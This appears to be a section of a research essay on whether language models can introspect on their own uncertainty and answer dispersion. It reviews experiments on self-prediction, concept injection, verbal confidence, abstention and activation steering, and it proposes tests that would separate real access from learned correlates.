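An outsider who forecasts the average gets a correlation of 0.91 with A's dispersion and also with B's. A forecaster that reads A's distribution perfectly scores 1.00, but one bad mistake, such as forecasting an entropy of 0 for question 8, lowers its score to 0.77. A forecaster with access can therefore score lower than one without it.

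Only questions 9 and 10 separate the two forecasters. The outsider gives both questions the same forecast, while a forecaster that reads A's distribution gives question 10 a higher forecast than question 9. One pair is weak evidence, because guessing gets the order right half the time. Guessing would get all five of five such pairs right only 3% of the time, but if the models differ on two questions in ten, finding five pairs takes 50 questions. Each question also needs enough samples to be sure that the models differ.

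Even a perfect score on these pairs would not rule out some learned correlates. If A's training data covered English bishops well and B's covered French ones, a forecaster with A's past results could order every pair by the country the question mentions. A might also contain an internal signal of how familiar a name is, which would be specific to A but would not depend on how A's answers are distributed.

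### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions for establishing introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning nobody could work out the correct report from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a representation of the model's own state, and not only from doing the task. For example, a model uses its activations to label a film review as positive, but nobody takes the label as a report about those activations.

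Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to the model's own activations. The model saw labelled examples and had to label new sentences. It did well, but the labels often matched the meaning of the sentence, such as whether the action was wrong. Singh and colleagues replaced them with labels from a probe trained on shuffled data. The new labels still depended on the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

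An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had a similar weakness. Its prompts contradicted a fact the model knows, for example by claiming that an artist who worked in Paris worked in London. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly the true and false answers appeared in its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the same task using only the fixed input vectors for two names. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

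| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Classifier, true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the models may have relied on different cues. But success on a task that a classifier can solve from two names can't establish that a model has privileged access.

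The other kind of experiment, first run on Anthropic's Claude models, meets the first condition. Researchers steer the model's activations toward a concept and ask whether it detects an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues suspected that models might only be detecting that something was unusual, so they added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. When Gemma 3 27B could reply only "injection" or "no injection", it never reported an injection on ordinary trials. It reported one on 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of trials with the obsessive prompt.

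They also let models choose between three replies. The table shows the percentage of the time Llama 3.1 70B gave each one, with one of the two prompts they tried.

| What the researchers did | Reply: nothing | Reply: injection | Reply: prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt, mainly because it often failed to detect the manipulation at all. When it did report something, it could barely distinguish the two. The manipulation was visible in the prompt, so careful reading would have been enough to identify it. Llama's failure may reflect poor reading as well as a lack of introspection.

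The experiment in which GPT-4o reported how it weighed product attributes does better on the first condition. The researchers trained random weights into the model without stating them, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model's guesses. As Singh and colleagues point out, training may have stored the weights as a fact about the model, so the reports don't show that it monitors its decisions. They also note that an outsider could estimate the weights by sampling many choices.

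Aoki and colleagues define strict privileged access as access to information that a model's internal states encode but that an observer can't reliably recover from its input and output texts. Whether dispersion qualifies depends on how many answers the observer sees, since one answer reveals little about it and 100 answers to the same question reveal nearly all of it. A fair comparison would give the observer the question and the model's past record, but no samples of its answers to that question.

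To apply their definition, Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score that depended on their activations. Because the text was fixed, the models couldn't raise the score by writing something different. In tests with neutral sentences, activations in the middle layer drifted toward positive sentiment whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. A few effects in other tests were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. The experiment tested control of internal states, which is probably harder than reporting them.

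### Changing confidence while the question stays the same

A causal test keeps the question fixed, changes something inside the model and checks whether the model's report changes accordingly. Access to dispersion would require two causal links. The model's answer distribution, or whatever produces it, must affect an internal signal, and that signal must affect the forecast. Researchers have mostly tested the second link, and they have done so with stated confidence rather than forecasts of dispersion.

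In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose a confidence category. Steering the activations at the line break immediately after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the position where the model writes its rating, steering had the largest effect in layers 30 to 35. The network apparently forms an estimate just after the answer and retrieves it when it writes the rating.

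Kumaran and colleagues also swapped activations at the line break between questions. Replacing those for a confident answer with those for an unsure one lowered stated confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The effect was larger than when they swapped activations between answers with similar confidence. The rating therefore doesn't come only from rereading the prompt. But the new activations may have encoded how obscure the other question seemed, so the signal could still be a learned correlate.

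Steering the activations at the token just before the answer, which produce the answer's first word, did not affect stated confidence. This makes accurate forecasts before answering seem less likely, because the signal behind stated confidence seems to form only once there is an answer to evaluate.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studied decisions instead of ratings. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option questions, then saw them again with the option to abstain, and abstained 57% of the time. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability of its chosen option in the first round, corrected for overconfidence. For one-token answers, this confidence is a rescaled measure of consistency. In a regression that also included question difficulty and features of the question's text, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor.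 The study measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders, which may not capture how hard a question looks.

The same study steered Gemma 3 27B and attributed 67% of the effect on abstention to a shift of probability between abstaining and the real options, and another 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems because the model always picked the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstaining is almost the same as making the model abstain less.

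Option probabilities and stated confidence were only loosely correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4) in the four models the study tested. Using both measures also predicted abstention better than using either alone. Stated confidence therefore evidently reflects more than how concentrated the option probabilities are.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC on average. Confidence calculated from the answer probabilities predicted both about equally well.

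A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict its decisions almost perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed from each measure the part it shared with the other. The table gives the median AUROCs of the remaining parts for the four models that answered without reasoning.

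| Measure, without the shared part | Predicting correctness | Predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Confidence from option probabilities | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of stated confidence contained almost no information about correctness but still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations right after the answer, before the prompt mentioned the option to withhold, predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. A probe at the end of the question reached only 0.68 and 0.53. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

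The link between the rating and the decision may come partly from the procedure. The models gave both with their own answer in the prompt, so anything that makes an answer look good on rereading would affect both. The confidence prompts also asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and a model might use a different signal to estimate how often it would give that answer.

None of these experiments changed a model's answer distribution and then checked whether its forecast of how much its answers would vary changed to match. Binder and colleagues came closest. They retrained GPT-4o on Claude's answers and found that its forecasts of its own answers partly shifted to match the new behaviour.

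### When the question disturbs the state

Asking a model to report its state can also change that state. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) reports that small models' ratings of states such as wellbeing and interest tracked their activations from before the rating question, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.76 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The revised version is *Don't Ask*, discussed earlier, which found that the rating question disturbs the state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The ratings were often more closely related to a different emotion-like state than to the one the question named. The models' ratings of themselves were related almost as closely to their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as to their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). So although the state causally influenced the ratings, they weren't specific to the right state or the right subject.

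Forecasts of dispersion avoid part of this problem because their target, the distribution of answers to the original prompt, stays the same when someone asks about it in a separate conversation. But the forecasting prompt may still disturb the internal signal the model needs. For example, a prompt that mentions uncertainty might lead the model to treat every question as harder. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's activations on both prompts.

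### Can a correlate amount to access?

One could object that every measurement relies on a correlate. A fuel gauge, for example, shows the height of a float rather than measuring the fuel directly. On this view, access means only that a network computes a signal that is specific to that network and reliably tracks the dispersion of its outputs, and that its forecasts depend on this signal.

Several definitions of introspection are close to this view, including Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* discusses another approach, in which a model introspects to the extent that it accurately answers questions about itself when nothing in its training directly indicates the answers. The paper warns that a model could meet this standard in ways that look quite different from introspection as people usually understand it.

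Research on human self-knowledge gives the objection some support. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which people judged their own memory by cues such as familiarity instead of by the memory itself. A standard that rules out all such cues would exclude much of what people call introspection. Some philosophers also hold that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A model that predicts its answer by working it out would be doing something similar. But this method is less useful for predicting dispersion, because thinking about when the bishop died produces a date, not the share of samples that would give that date.

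Access does need some intermediate signal, as the objection says, but it matters how that signal depends on the quantity it tracks. Suppose a car had a second fuel gauge that calculated the remaining fuel from the distance driven since the last fill-up. This gauge would be inside the car and specific to it, and it would usually agree with the float gauge. But if the tank leaked, only the float gauge would show the loss. A familiarity signal inside a model is like the distance-based gauge. It tracks dispersion because models usually give consistent answers about familiar names, and it fails when they don't.

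Researchers could test whether a model's forecasts of its own answers rely on familiarity by fine-tuning it on invented biographies of two bishops. The biographies of one bishop would all give the same date of death, while those of the other would be split evenly among five dates. The model would be equally familiar with both names, but its answers about the date of death should vary much more for the second bishop. A forecast based only on familiarity would be the same for both.

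A model could still pass by having learned that its sources disagree about the second bishop, which an outsider could also learn from the same biographies. To check for this, the researchers could intervene inside the network to suppress four of the five dates, so that the model nearly always gives the fifth. A forecast based on the learned fact would still predict varied answers, while one based on the current distribution would predict consistent ones. The intervention would have to leave the forecasting mechanism intact, which would be hard to verify.

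A forecast that followed the distribution through all these changes would depend on the model's own distribution rather than on a learned correlate as defined here. It seems reasonable to call this access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* would also require that no outside method do as well with the same amount of computation.

Singh and colleagues would require more than this before calling it introspection. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be accurate and causally linked to the state without monitoring the state as such. They don't offer a decisive test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. But they suggest the evidence would be stronger if a signal covered all the relevant cases, if later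 computation used it as information about the model's own processing, and if researchers could separate it from the cues that trigger it.

A signal for dispersion should respond to ambiguous questions, conflicting sources and missing knowledge, not just to unfamiliar names. The model should also use the signal to hedge or abstain. Someone who only wants to avoid sampling can accept a forecast that passes the causal tests, even if the network doesn't represent the distribution as its own. Whether it does matters for the stronger claim that a model monitors its own uncertainty.

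### Is dispersion the uncertainty or a sign of it?

A model with access to the spread of its answers might still lack access to its uncertainty, depending on how the two are related. On one view, they are the same thing. A model's stated confidence in an answer is then correct only if it matches how often the model gives that answer when sampled, so 90% is wrong for an answer it gives 60% of the time. On this view, a model that predicts this frequency by reading its own distribution has access to its uncertainty.

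Sampling settings are a problem for this view. At temperature 0, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, but that doesn't make it certain. Choosing temperature 1 as the standard doesn't fully solve the problem. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had to apply a temperature of 4.1 to bring GPT-4o's option probabilities into line with its accuracy. With four options, that temperature lowers a 99% probability for one of them to 57% if the other three are equally likely. Sampling at temperature 1 would still produce that option 99 times in 100, so it isn't obvious whether 99% or 57% is the model's real confidence.

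Dispersion can also be high without any uncertainty about the facts, as when a model may name any composite number it likes.

The alternative is that dispersion is only a sign of uncertainty. How much the answers vary would then depend on some internal state, but also on the temperature, post-training and the number of acceptable answers. A model could have access to that state and still forecast its dispersion badly, because it lacks information about how strongly post-training has concentrated its outputs. It could also forecast its dispersion well from records of its behaviour, without access to the state.

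The confidence studies fit this second view somewhat better. Stated confidence added a good deal to predictions of abstention beyond what the option probabilities provided, whereas it should add little if uncertainty were just the spread of those probabilities. But this doesn't establish that the additional signal is uncertainty, since Kumaran found that it was related to the model's readiness to stand by an answer and hardly at all to whether the answer was right.

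Self-prediction is about a model's outputs, so researchers should test it against samples on either view. The views differ on what an accurate forecast implies about the model's uncertainty. If the spread of outputs is only a sign of uncertainty, researchers also need evidence from other behaviour that should depend on uncertainty, such as abstaining, asking for help or looking something up.

If researchers train a model to give its most common answer to each question every time, without teaching it any new facts, its answers will stop varying. If the model still forecasts that they will vary, it has failed at self-prediction, although it may be correctly reporting that it doesn't know the answer.
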